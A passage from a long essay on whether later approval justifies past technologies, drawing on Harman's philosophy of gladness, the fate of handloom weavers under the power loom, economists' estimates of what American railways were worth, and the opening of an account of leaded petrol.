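The problem also makes our approval less useful as evidence. It is not surprising that few people wish nobody had invented farming, since they would be wishing away themselves and everyone they love. The best witnesses are people who were already adults when an invention arrived, because they would have existed anyway and remember life before it. In most of the world, the last such witnesses to farming died thousands of years ago.

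People's attachments can also commit them to affirming farming. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that people deeply attached to a person or project can't help affirming whatever made it possible, including things they would otherwise deplore. One of his examples is comfortable people whose worthwhile pursuits depend on unjust inequality. Diamond describes his opponents as crediting farming with the Parthenon and Bach's B minor Mass. On Wallace's view, a musician who has built her life around Bach is committed to affirming the farms that fed him and the princes who lived off them. She can still believe that farming was a bad bargain for the peasants. Wallace finds this troubling and doesn't treat such affirmation as evidence that the bargain was good.

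### "I'll be glad I did it"

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), explains why later approval can be a bad guide to an earlier choice. Harman first imagines deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. If she works, she'll be glad tomorrow that she did, so she should work. This seems like good reasoning. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking about having a child. If the girl has one now, she will love him and be glad she had him, so she should have him now. This reasoning has the same form but seems bad.

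One possible explanation is that people are sometimes mistaken to be glad. Someone might take a drug that makes her happy with terrible choices, or return from an expedition with misleading evidence that it was worthwhile. Harman sets these cases aside because the young mother isn't confused about anything.

Harman then states the principle that the reasoning seems to need, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later prefer it, that this preference will be reasonable, and that she won't by then have become a worse judge of facts or values. A similar principle for beliefs is quite plausible. If you know that better evidence will convince you tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, you should already think so today.

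Harman argues that the principle for desires is false, and that it can't be saved by calling the mother's later preference unreasonable. The mother can accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer things as they are, because she loves her son and waiting would have given her a different child. She had no such reason at fourteen, when she had no son to love. By twenty she has come to love him, but she hasn't learned anything that makes early motherhood look wiser. Beliefs are different because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, whereas what we can reasonably prefer changes with whom we love.

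If the girl waits and has a son called Tommy in her twenties, she'll be glad about that too, so the same reasoning supports both having a child now and waiting. Harman says this proves that something has gone wrong but doesn't explain what, since one might conclude that neither choice would be a mistake, and Harman thinks one could be. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children, is only just coping, and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the fifth child, she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with her prudence. She would feel more strongly about the worse choice, so how strongly people feel that they couldn't do without farming isn't a good guide to whether it was the better choice.

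Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) accepts much of this but argues that Harman still trusts gladness too much. Harman's other main example is a couple deciding whether to cure their baby's deafness, and Howard rejects her assumption that it is worse to be deaf. Howard instead uses the story of an old French clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. She argues that the clown's gladness doesn't justify what his father did, because it doesn't show how he would have felt with his legs intact. On her view, predicting that someone will be glad of a choice supports it only if he would also have regretted the alternative, and the clown would presumably have been glad of working legs.

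### From "I am glad" to a rule for everyone

Harman also looks at two arguments, one about deafness and one about abortion, that start from one person's gladness and end in a rule for everyone. The abortion argument is closer to farming, because in both cases the people who approve would not exist otherwise.

| Harman's general argument about abortion | The same argument about inventions |
|---|---|
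| I am glad my mother did not have an abortion. | We are glad our ancestors took up farming. |
| This preference is reasonable, and everyone should share it. | Hardly anyone would undo farming, and rightly. |
| So everyone should have had this preference before my birth. | So foragers should have wanted farming too. |
| My case is not special. | Farming is not special, and the new invention is of the same kind. |
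| So in general everyone should prefer that women not have abortions. | So in general people should prefer that inventions go ahead. |
| So nobody should have an abortion. | So we should go ahead with this one. |

Harman objects only to this argument about abortion, which people can oppose or defend on other grounds. She accepts that the gladness is reasonable, but rejects the inference that people should have had the same preference before there was anyone to be attached to. People who argue from past technologies usually skip this step. They rarely ask what the foragers should have wanted, and go directly from our approval of old inventions to approval of the new one.

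A defender can reply that the argument is a forecast that the new invention will prove worth it, not a rule about what to prefer. If this means that people will one day be glad of the invention, the forecast is probably true, because any invention that reshapes the world will in time be judged by people who owe it their lives and much of what they love. But the forecast would be just as true of an invention that made the world worse.

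If everyone had kept foraging, the few million people alive today would be glad of that too. If someone described wheat fields and cities to them and asked whether their ancestors should have settled down, most would surely say no, because they would have their own children and songs. The closest real example is the Kalahari forager with his mongongo nuts, who had farming neighbours but was not tempted to farm.

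How much approval should change our minds depends on how much likelier it is if farming was good than if it was bad:

odds that farming was good, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval, if good) / P(approval, if bad).

If 99% of people would approve of farming had it been good for humanity, and 97% would approve had it been bad, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, so learning that everyone approves should barely change our view of whether farming was good. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to see why the true ones would be far apart. Approval is evidence against the very worst outcomes, because people whose lives were unbearable might well wish they had never been born.

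### When gladness is good evidence

Harman still thinks the reasoning usually works. She is glad to have worked on her paper because it mattered more than the film, which is also why she should have worked on it. So gladness is a reason to think a choice was right unless something defeats it. The defeaters she lists include cases where the gladness comes from love for someone who would not otherwise exist, or from being unable to identify with the person one would have been. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, suggests asking people for their reasons to tell whether their gladness is good evidence. If a parent says her life is better for having had a child, and her only reason is that otherwise she wouldn't have him, we learn little from her testimony. We can learn from her if she has thought about what she gained, what she gave up and how the other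 life would have gone.

Many people would pass this test on farming by saying that parents today can expect their children to grow up. Myers would have died of peritonitis at eight without modern medicine, and his three children all reached adulthood, whereas Charles Darwin, though prosperous, lost three of his ten. People can be glad of this without being attached to the modern world. A forager who had buried two children would have wanted the same thing, before farming had shaped anyone's life or attachments. This is the best reply to Harman's objection, and it seems right but incomplete.

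But once a defender gives this reason, the argument rests on the fall in child deaths, and the approval only draws attention to it. The defender then has to say what caused the fall and when it came. Myers doubts that farming reduced child deaths at first, and he credits the improvement to farming together with hygiene and medicine. Farming deserves some of that credit, since it is hard to imagine hospitals without cities or cities without farms. But it is also partly to blame for the children who died of malnutrition and crowd diseases in the thousands of years before the improvement, whose parents never saw the gains. Those gains have also been unequal. Diamond asked in 1987 whether it was better to be a peasant farmer in Ethiopia or a forager in the Kalahari, and he clearly didn't think the answer was obvious.

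A forager 10,000 years ago would have been right to give up a great deal for her children to survive. But farming would have brought her more grain, more babies and, in many places, sicker children.

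## Textile machinery: who lost and who gained

Between about 1770 and 1850, British manufacturers moved cotton cloth production from homes into mechanized factories. Defenders of new technology often cite the power loom, but it also ruined handloom weaving, a trade that had employed more than 200,000 people. Unlike the first farmers, the weavers left a record of what they thought. They petitioned Parliament repeatedly, and in 1835 a committee of MPs took evidence on their condition. Many of the weavers were already adults when the power loom came into use, so they could compare life before and after.

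### The weavers' golden age

Spinners twist fibre into yarn, and weavers cross the threads on a loom to make cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 better mules needed only 300.

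Women all over England spun at home until cheap factory yarn took that work away. The economic historian Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, regards this as the first large-scale technological unemployment. Without the wives' earnings, farm labourers' families ate potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef.

In the cotton districts things went better. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but then stopped, because all that cheap yarn needed weaving and anyone who lost a spinning job could learn to weave. By Allen's count Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. A weaver earned 75 old pence (75d) a week in 1770 and 276d in 1805, the peak year, according to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. (Twelve pence made a shilling and 240 made a pound.)

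Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote that many economists of the day took spinning as their example and expected every new machine to be as painless. These economists were judging new technologies by a single past success. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think what was happening to the weavers probably persuaded him.

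Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, designed a power loom in the 1780s but never made a profit from it. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful one in 1802. It was slow, sending the shuttle across about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. Allen argues that the power loom, which ended the weavers' prosperity, could compete only because their labour had become so expensive. If weavers had still earned as much relative to labourers as they did in 1770, a power loom would have needed a speed of about 70 to undercut them, which engineers didn't reach until around 1820.

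The power loom probably wasn't the main cause of the first fall in handloom weavers' pay, although Acemoglu and Johnson link the two. By Allen's estimate, power looms wove only 10% of British cotton cloth in 1820, when weavers' pay had already more than halved. Weaving was easy to learn, and about 56,000 more people had joined the trade since 1806. After 1820, power looms caused the rest of the fall in pay, as their share of the cloth rose to 55% by 1832 and 95% by 1845.

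### A weaver born in 1780

A weaver born in 1780 who stayed in the trade earned 240d a week at 26, about twice the pay of a cotton factory worker. He earned 99d at 40 and 75d at 50. Prices were about 10% higher in the early to mid-1820s than at the start of the century, so cheaper goods did not make up for his lost wages.

In 1814, a weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire had 46 shillings and 9 pence a week left after rent and loom repairs for food, clothing and the like. In 1832 it had 7 shillings and 9 pence. Weavers may have exaggerated their poverty when they petitioned for help, but the Hammonds found similar accounts from people who had no sympathy for the weavers.

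Few handloom weavers could move to the factories, which employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820 and preferred women and children because they were cheaper and easier to control. Some men also refused to go. The historian E. P. Thompson described a family life built around the loom, in which people could talk and sing as they worked and choose when to eat.

The next table shows three generations of such a family alongside average real (price-adjusted) earnings in Britain. The figures come from Crafts, who uses Allen's series, and are rescaled here so that 1800 is 100.

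| Year | Age of weaver born in 1780 | Age of child born in 1805 | Age of grandchild born in 1830 | Average real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 20 | – | – | 100 |
| 1810 | 30 | 5 | – | 100 |
| 1820 | 40 | 15 | – | 102 |
| 1830 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 105 |
| 1840 | 60 | 35 | 10 | 116 |
| 1850 | 70 | 45 | 20 | 136 |
| 1860 | – | 55 | 30 | 142 |

Even the average worker gained almost nothing during this weaver's working life, and the weaver did far worse than average. His child might have gained in middle age, but not by working in a cotton mill, where real pay hardly rose between 1820 and about 1850. His grandchild was the first of the three to start work in good times.

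Some of the children died before middle age. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, far faster than its sewers and water supply grew, and parts of the city had 33 privies for 7,095 people. Death rates in the textile towns rose from the 1820s. Child labour increased too, especially in factories and mines. Children had always worked at home looms, winding bobbins and watching for faults, but in a mill they worked long hours under an overseer. Parliament barred children under nine from cotton mills in 1819 but didn't appoint inspectors to enforce such rules until 1833.

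People outside Britain also suffered. The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and enslaved people picked most of it. Planters forcibly moved many of them across the Deep South to do this work. They and their children could not expect to benefit from the higher wages of Victorian Lancashire.

### The Luddites and Parliament

The best-known resistance came from the Luddites, who claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. They began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 by smashing the frames on which knitters made stockings. Knitters had already been using such frames for two centuries. The Luddites there mostly broke the frames of employers who cut pay or sold shoddy stockings, and often left others in the same village alone. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand destroyed the machines replacing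 them, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities hanged seventeen men in York in January 1813.

The workers had few peaceful ways to press their case. Laws of 1799 and 1800 banned them from joining together to seek higher pay, and the ban lasted until 1824. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808. Factory owners agreed among themselves not to hire workers who had left other local mills, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that the government didn't enforce the law against them. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, gathered in Manchester to call for a reformed Parliament, and cavalry rode into the crowd.

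The handloom weavers who feared the power loom were right about what it would do to them, and their grandchildren's prosperity doesn't make that fear mistaken. Yet people now use "Luddite" for someone who irrationally fears machines.

### How much the average worker gained

Historians have argued for more than a century about how ordinary British workers as a whole fared. The pessimists' main evidence is a series by Charles Feinstein, who found in 1998 that real wages rose by only 12% between 1780 and 1840. Output per worker rose by 46% over the same years, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Allen named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists in the 1840s of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

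Others find larger gains. For 1780 to 1840, Crafts lists estimates of a 35% rise by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who studied people hired by the year, and a 46.5% rise by Gregory Clark. Allen's own revision of Feinstein's prices gives 18%.

Much of the disagreement with Clark is about the price of bread and how much of it people bought. In 2005 Clark put bread and flour at 18.5% of a working family's budget, whereas Feinstein had put them at about 30%. Clark's figure relied partly on an estimate in a 1734 political pamphlet. He later raised the figure, but Acemoglu and Johnson still prefer Allen's index, largely because they distrust Clark's bread prices.

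Crafts uses the pessimists' wage figures but reaches a less gloomy conclusion. With newer figures for national output, he finds that output per worker rose by only about 38% between 1780 and 1840. He also finds that workers' share of national income didn't fall in the first half of the nineteenth century. The share going to owners of capital grew at the expense of landlords, whose rents shrank from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. Workers could keep their share and still feel little better off because the goods Britain made fell in price faster than the goods workers bought. Cotton cloth got much cheaper, but much of it went abroad, and poor families spent most of their money on food.

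Population growth also held wages down. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson attribute the stagnation of wages to it and reject the common view that capital took most of the gains (*When Did Growth Begin?*, 2021; final version published in 2025). Crafts estimates that, under the conditions of earlier centuries, such population growth would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. They rose slightly instead, which he calls "really quite a good outcome". If he is right, the average worker did better than she would have without economic growth, though textile machinery was only one source of that growth.

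*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by the technology think tank ITIF, calls the pessimistic history "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". "Contested" is fair for the average worker but not for handloom weavers, whose real pay collapsed whichever price index one uses. Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating".

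### Why pay rose after 1850

Wages depend on how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can stay flat even when output per worker rises sharply. If a machine lets one minder do the work of ten weavers, output per worker rises tenfold, but a second minder with no machine to mind adds nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation helps workers mainly when it comes with new tasks that need people. Spinning machines happened to create such work in weaving, but power looms created too little. From the 1830s, and more widely after 1850, railways and heavy industry needed people for design, maintenance, repairs and accounting. Over the same period, more men got the vote and unions became able to bargain, so workers could claim part of the gains. On this view, neither the long wait for higher wages nor the harshness of the early factories was inevitable.

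Allen explains the delay in wage growth differently. In his model, new technology raised the demand for capital, which raised profits, and capitalists invested their savings from those profits in factories and machines. Wages rose along with output once investment had caught up with what the technology required, around mid-century.

If Allen is right, the low wages that hurt the first generations of workers helped finance the gains of later ones, and more generous terms for workers would have slowed those gains. Acemoglu and Johnson's account would imply instead that Britain could have had much of the growth on better terms for workers. Both accounts could be partly true, since new tasks and new capital arrived at about the same time.

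### When a gain to some can justify a loss to others

Today's approval of the power loom comes from people who benefited from it, while the weavers it harmed are dead and can't be asked. Descendants can truthfully say they are glad of the machines, but that doesn't settle what the weavers were owed, just as someone who inherits a house can't forgive the builder's unpaid wages.

One justification for the machines, despite the losses, is that the winners gained enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests of this kind in 1939, and mechanisation surely passes them over a century or more. But the tests require only that the winners could compensate the losers, so a country can pass even if the winners keep all their gains.

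A stricter standard requires the winners to actually compensate the losers. Later, richer generations couldn't pay the weavers of 1820 directly, but the government could have borrowed the money and left them to repay it. Raising the pay of all 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 to the 124d that factory workers earned would have cost about £1.3 million a year, less than half a percent of a national income of roughly £300 million. Restoring the 240d of 1806 would have cost £7.3 million, or about 2%. The higher target is hard to defend, because it would have preserved boom wages that machines had created. Either payment might have drawn more people into a dying trade unless Parliament had limited it to existing weavers.

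Parliament did compensate other people. In 1809 it awarded Cartwright £10,000 because manufacturers had infringed his power loom patents. In 1833 it voted £20 million to slave owners for the loss of the people they had enslaved. It borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers didn't finish repaying the debt until 2015.

A weaver's consent could also justify his loss. A weaver told in 1806 that the looms would ruin him but make his grandchildren prosperous might well have agreed for their sake. He might also have asked why he had to bear so much of the loss when mill owners and landlords could share it. But nobody asked for his consent, and he probably had no vote.

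### What blocking the machines would have cost

In September 2026 Sam Altman, who had earlier cited the lamplighter in defence of AI, told the United Nations that AI could bring either a new Renaissance or "a new Industrial Revolution of upheaval and disarray". Koopman (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* that the Industrial Revolution was the best thing that ever happened to ordinary people's living standards. The share of English children who die before the age of five has fallen from about one in three around 1800 to about one in 200 now.

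The optimists' case is stronger than the weavers' sympathisers usually admit. Real wages grew by about 1.3% a year between 1840 and 1900. If protecting the weavers had delayed that growth by a decade, wages in every later year of the period would have been about an eighth lower. That would have affected millions of workers, compared with a few hundred thousand weavers. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by 1814–16, so a ban on the machines might have moved the trade to foreign mills and ruined the weavers anyway.

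Delaying power looms would not necessarily have delayed everything else. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers even in 1851, and steam power added little to productivity before 1830. However, a Parliament that banned looms might have gone on to ban railways, and that risk is probably the optimists' best reason to resist even a small ban.

Parliament could also have let the looms spread while allowing unions, enforcing limits on children's hours earlier and supporting weavers who were too old to move. Slowing the spread would have helped less than one might expect, because the looms already took about 25 years to go from weaving 10% of the cloth to 95%, and pay had collapsed near the start. The minimum wage that weavers wanted might even have backfired, since on Allen's account high wages for weavers made the power loom worth building. In Ulster,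 where wages were low, linen weavers kept their handlooms until the 1850s, when power looms came in after famine and emigration had made labour scarce and raised wages.

Money from general taxation would not have given manufacturers this reason to mechanise faster. It would have left investors with somewhat less to invest, which slows growth in Allen's model, but the delay would have been small because the sum was less than half a percent of national income.

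## Railways: estimating what would have happened without them

Whether Britain should have stopped the power loom depends on what it would have lost by doing so. Economists have studied that kind of question most intensively for American railways. As with electricity, the fair comparison is with a country that never had them. Without railways, the United States would have dug more canals, improved more roads and farmed different land, so the railways were worth only what they added beyond those alternatives.

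### Fogel's social saving

Historians used to think railways were obviously important. Christopher Savage wrote in 1959 that their influence on American development "can hardly be overemphasized". In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats. The economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) that this shift proves only that railways were cheaper, possibly by very little.

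Fogel imagines a Chicago merchant who earns nine cents a bushel on wheat worth ninety cents. If sending it by rail saves him two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22%, so he switches and so do his competitors. Yet the saving on all the wheat shipped east and south would be only $3.3 million a year, compared with national output of about $12 billion. So nearly everyone can have good reason to adopt an invention that is only slightly better than what it replaced.

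Fogel therefore calculated what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same freight between the same places without railways:

social saving = (cost per ton-mile without railways − cost per ton-mile by rail) × ton-miles carried.

A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. If railways carry 100 million ton-miles at 1 cent each, and shipping by boat and wagon would have cost 3 cents, the social saving is 2 cents times 100 million, or $2 million.

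Fogel estimated what it would have cost to ship wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890 without railways. If wagons were the only alternative, at about 25 cents a ton-mile against less than a cent by rail, the railways saved more than a third of national output. But all the main Midwestern markets were on navigable water, and boats from Chicago to New York charged 0.14 cents a ton-mile for wheat, against 0.52 cents by rail. Although water routes were about 70% longer, Fogel's first estimate was that boats would have carried the goods for $38 million a year less than the railways.

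He then estimated the costs that the boats' rates left out. Lost cargo, reloading, wagon trips to towns away from the water and public spending on waterways came to $60 million a year. Boats were also slow, and couldn't run for about five months of the year. To make up for this, merchants could have kept an extra half-year's supply in the East, which would have cost $48 million in interest and storage. On balance, railways saved $70 million, or 0.6% of national output. Fogel rounded this to about 1%, a loss he reckoned would have set the economy back three months.

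Short trips from farms to the nearest market were a harder case because the alternative was often a wagon. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel assumed that without railways farmers would abandon all land more than 40 miles from navigable water, and he counted the rent on that land as lost. This brought the total for farm goods to 2.7% of national output. He then extended the estimate to all freight, but not passengers, and got at most 4.7%. He also planned 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have paid for themselves in a country without railways, and checked the gradients along the routes.

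### Why the figure is both too high and too low

Fogel's formula overstates the benefit because it holds the amount of freight fixed. In the example above, some of the 100 million ton-miles were worth sending at 1 cent but not at 3. A shipper willing to pay up to 1.5 cents gains half a cent per ton-mile from the railway, but the formula counts this gain as 2 cents. If shipments were inversely proportional to the price, so that tripling the price cut them to a third, the real gain would be about $1.1 million rather than $2 million.

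*Social Savings*, Leunig's (2010) review of the method, shows that the error grows with the size of the price cut and with how strongly customers respond to it. British rail passengers in 1865 would otherwise have gone by stagecoach at about eight times the price. On one set of estimates, the social saving for them is 4.5 times the real gain. The error is smaller for American farm freight. Fogel later calculated that letting demand respond as in the example would lower his farm figure by 28%.

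He accepted this bias because he wanted an upper limit. If even an inflated figure was only a few per cent, railways could not have been indispensable.

But the figure is an upper limit only if cheaper transport changes nothing except the cost of transport. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap freight lets other industries grow, and that larger firms often produce more cheaply. He suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving, though he didn't name an industry where this had happened. Leunig gives the example of Sears, a mail-order company that had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could hardly have delivered its goods by canal. The method also can't show how much railways helped move the country from farming to industry, because it assumes the pattern of production would have been the same without them.

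### Market access

One alternative is to compare counties that got a railway with counties that didn't. But a new line may take business from the next county, and the difference between them would then partly reflect relocated trade rather than growth in total trade.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, get round this by measuring how cheaply each county could trade with all the others, which they call its market access. It is approximately

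market access = sum, over every other county, of its population × (trade cost)^−θ.

They express trade cost as a multiple of the value of the goods, so 1 means free transport and 1.2 means transport adds 20%. θ determines how quickly trade falls as costs rise. They use a value of 3.8, so a market where transport adds 20% counts half as much as one with free transport.

Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped railways and waterways, worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties in 1870 and in 1890, and compared changes in market access with changes in the price of farmland. Land can't move, so buyers bid up its price when farms on it can sell their crops more easily. Across 2,327 counties, a 1% rise in market access raised land values by about 1.1%. Companies may have built lines where land was about to rise in value anyway, but the result was similar using only markets more than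 100 miles away. Access to those markets depends mainly on track built elsewhere.

They then removed every railway from the 1890 map and estimated that farmland would have lost 63.5% of its value, a loss worth 3.4% of national output a year. The version they published in 2016 gives 60% and 3.2%.

This is only a little above Fogel's 2.7%, but he meant his figure as a ceiling, and theirs leaves out gains to consumers, to industry and from new inventions. They also find that the canals he proposed would have made up only 13% of the loss, because railways ran close to far more farms than any plausible canal system could. He had thought the canals would make up about 30% of the loss on local freight. Their method could never have given a very large answer, though, because losing the value of all the country's farmland would have cost only 5.35% of output a year.

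### Adding factories and immigrants

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, start from manufacturing and get much larger figures. American factories of the time spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. In a textbook economy, firms expand until another dollar of inputs produces only a dollar's worth of goods, so there is little net gain if a railway leads a factory to grow a bit more. When inputs cost 80 cents per dollar of sales, another dollar of inputs produces about $1.25 of goods. Firms were too small, perhaps because they charged high mark-ups or couldn't borrow enough, and railways led them to expand.

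Suppose a railway saves a factory $100 on freight and leads it to use an extra $1,000 of inputs, which it turns into goods worth $1,250. Fogel's method counts the $100, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg would add the $250 by which the value of the goods exceeds the cost of the inputs.

They estimate that without railways, and with the same number of people, the United States in 1890 would have lost a further 5.5% of national output in this way, bringing the total loss to about three times Fogel's estimate of the saving on transport. But many people had come to America because its economy was growing. If the population had instead been small enough to keep workers as well off as they actually were in 1890, it would have been 66% smaller, and the loss would have been 26.7%.

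| What the estimate covers | Yearly loss without railways in 1890, as a share of national output |
|---|---|
| Long-distance farm freight, if wagons were the only alternative (Fogel) | more than 33% |
| Long-distance farm freight, with waterways available (Fogel) | about 1% |
| All farm freight (Fogel's book) | 2.7% |
| All freight (Fogel's book) | 4.7% |
| Value of farmland (Donaldson and Hornbeck) | 3.4%, later 3.2% |
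| Smaller factories and farms, same population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 5.5%, plus the saving on transport |
| Smaller factories and farms, smaller population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 26.7%, plus the fall in land values |

The largest realistic figure depends heavily on how inefficient the rest of the economy was. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that farms were about as inefficient as factories. If only factories were inefficient, the loss falls from 26.7% to 16.5%, and if no sector was, this kind of loss disappears. Their margin of error, from 24.7% to 26.9%, covers only the uncertainty in measuring the inefficiency, so it makes the estimate look much more certain than it is.

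It is also unclear how bad a loss of 26.7% would be, since, as with farming, that depends on whether one cares about the total or the average. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume in that scenario that American workers are no worse off. Much of the output is missing because the people who produced it would have stayed in Europe or never been born. If the population stayed the same, output would fall much less, but workers' real wages would fall by about a third, because people would crowd into the places that boats could reach and pay more for goods there.

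### The next best option, and when it would have come

Much of the variation comes from what would have replaced the railways. Fogel's figure for long-distance freight drops from a third of national output to about 1% if boats could have carried it. The most valuable lines replaced wagons on bad roads. The busiest lines could be among the least valuable, because they tended to follow routes that already had good canals. Albert Fishlow estimated that the trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the American railways' social saving.

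Countries with few canals gained more from railways. Leunig reports estimates of roughly 20–40% of national output for Mexico in 1910 and Brazil in 1913, compared with about 4% for British freight in 1865. Yet Britons and Mexicans would presumably both have refused to give up their railways, so asking people whether they would undo an invention can't show whether the gain was 4% or 40%.

But Fogel probably overestimated the next best alternative to railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that the extra canals he proposed would have made up for only 12% of the loss they estimate from removing the railways. By their figures, America would have been much better off with railways that charged double than with canals alone.

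They also calculate how much national output the country would have lost in 1890, in the smaller-population scenario, if it had stopped building railways earlier. The loss would have been 2.6% if building had stopped in 1880, 9.9% if it had stopped in 1870, and 22.3% if it had stopped in 1850. A ten-year pause from 1880 would therefore have cost about a tenth as much as never having railways.

As with the printing press, stopping one inventor would probably only have delayed railways, since several British engineers were running steam locomotives by 1820. Motor lorries would have taken over much of the work in the twentieth century anyway. Suppose an invention adds 5% to national output every year, and somebody else would have invented it four years later. The inventor's contribution is then about 20% of one year's output in total, although people a century later will credit him with the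 whole 5% every year. He deserves more credit if the early start also sped up other inventions, which is quite possible with something as widely used as railways.

This matters when deciding whether to delay a technology for a few years. The loss from waiting is the benefit the technology would have brought in those years, plus any lasting setback to growth. That loss may still be too large to justify waiting, but it is usually much smaller than the value of the technology itself.

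### What the estimates leave out

A national total doesn't show who gained and who lost, as the handloom weavers' experience illustrates. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that railway companies kept only about 7% of the yearly gain, which is good evidence that an invention can be worth far more than its owners earn from it. They don't work out how the rest was divided. Some river towns lost business when railways let their customers buy elsewhere.

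Other losses don't appear in the figures. Trains were killing thousands of Americans a year by 1890. Railways also helped settlers take over the land of Native American peoples. An estimate based on land prices includes the rising value of the settlers' farms as a benefit but doesn't subtract what those peoples lost.

The estimates also leave out some benefits. Fogel's 4.7% excludes benefits to passengers, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg leave out new management methods, the growth of cities and any effect on invention. About a third of the Midwest's surplus grain went abroad, so some of the gain from cheap transport went to people in Europe and South America who ate bread made from American grain, while farmers there faced new competition. None of these methods involves asking people what they would need to be paid to go without railways, as economists now do for social media in experiments.

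The estimates run from 1% to 27%, so a sceptic could reasonably say they are no better than guesses. Fishlow and Fogel were both careful and used the same method, yet Fishlow's estimate for 1890 was about double Fogel's. The best reply is Leunig's, that before the 1960s nobody had put any value on the railways. Historians could call them decisive without saying what would have happened otherwise. Fogel had to specify the alternative, down to the gradients of his canals, so Donaldson and Hornbeck could map the same canals half a century later and show that they would have helped less than he thought.

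Estimates also help in judging objections that sound decisive. Before Fogel's paper, people often dismissed boats as a substitute for trains because boats were slow and stopped for the winter. Fogel complained that the costs of these drawbacks seemed "limited only by the intuition of the disputants", and estimated them at $48 million a year, or 0.4% of national output.

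## Leaded petrol and CFCs: inventions that were withdrawn

People have given up some inventions because of the harm they did. Two of the best known, leaded petrol and CFCs, came from Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and in 1928 he led the small team that developed CFCs for refrigerators. Both inventions solved real problems and sold all over the world.

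### The warnings about lead

An engine knocks when some of its fuel explodes too early, which wastes power and can damage the engine. A small dose of tetraethyl lead prevented this, and oil companies soon began adding it to petrol. Midgley had reason to know the compound was dangerous, since he took several weeks off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning.

In 1924 workers handling the compound at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell violently ill. Four-fifths of them had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Staff had been calling the place the "looney gas building". Midgley responded by washing his hands in the compound in front of reporters and breathing its vapour for a minute.

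The deaths proved that the concentrated liquid was dangerous, which nobody disputed. It was harder to tell whether exhaust fumes would harm people who breathed a little lead every day for years. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Companies stopped selling leaded petrol in 1925 while a government committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers. After a few months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might do harm and called for more research. Sales resumed in 1926. For about the next forty years the lead and motor industries paid for most of the research.

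Midgley also knew that ethanol stopped knocking. But it took far more ethanol than lead to do so, and General Motors could control the lead additive through patents. So lead's advantage over the next best option was mostly cost and profit.

Doctors had recognised severe lead poisoning for centuries, but there was no convincing evidence that low exposure reduced children's IQ until 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. Even in the 1970s, American health officials became concerned only when blood lead reached 60 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl). Symptoms such as stomach pain and clumsiness appear at about that level, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in the teeth of children who seemed healthy, and found that those with more lead did worse on IQ tests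 and behaved worse at school.

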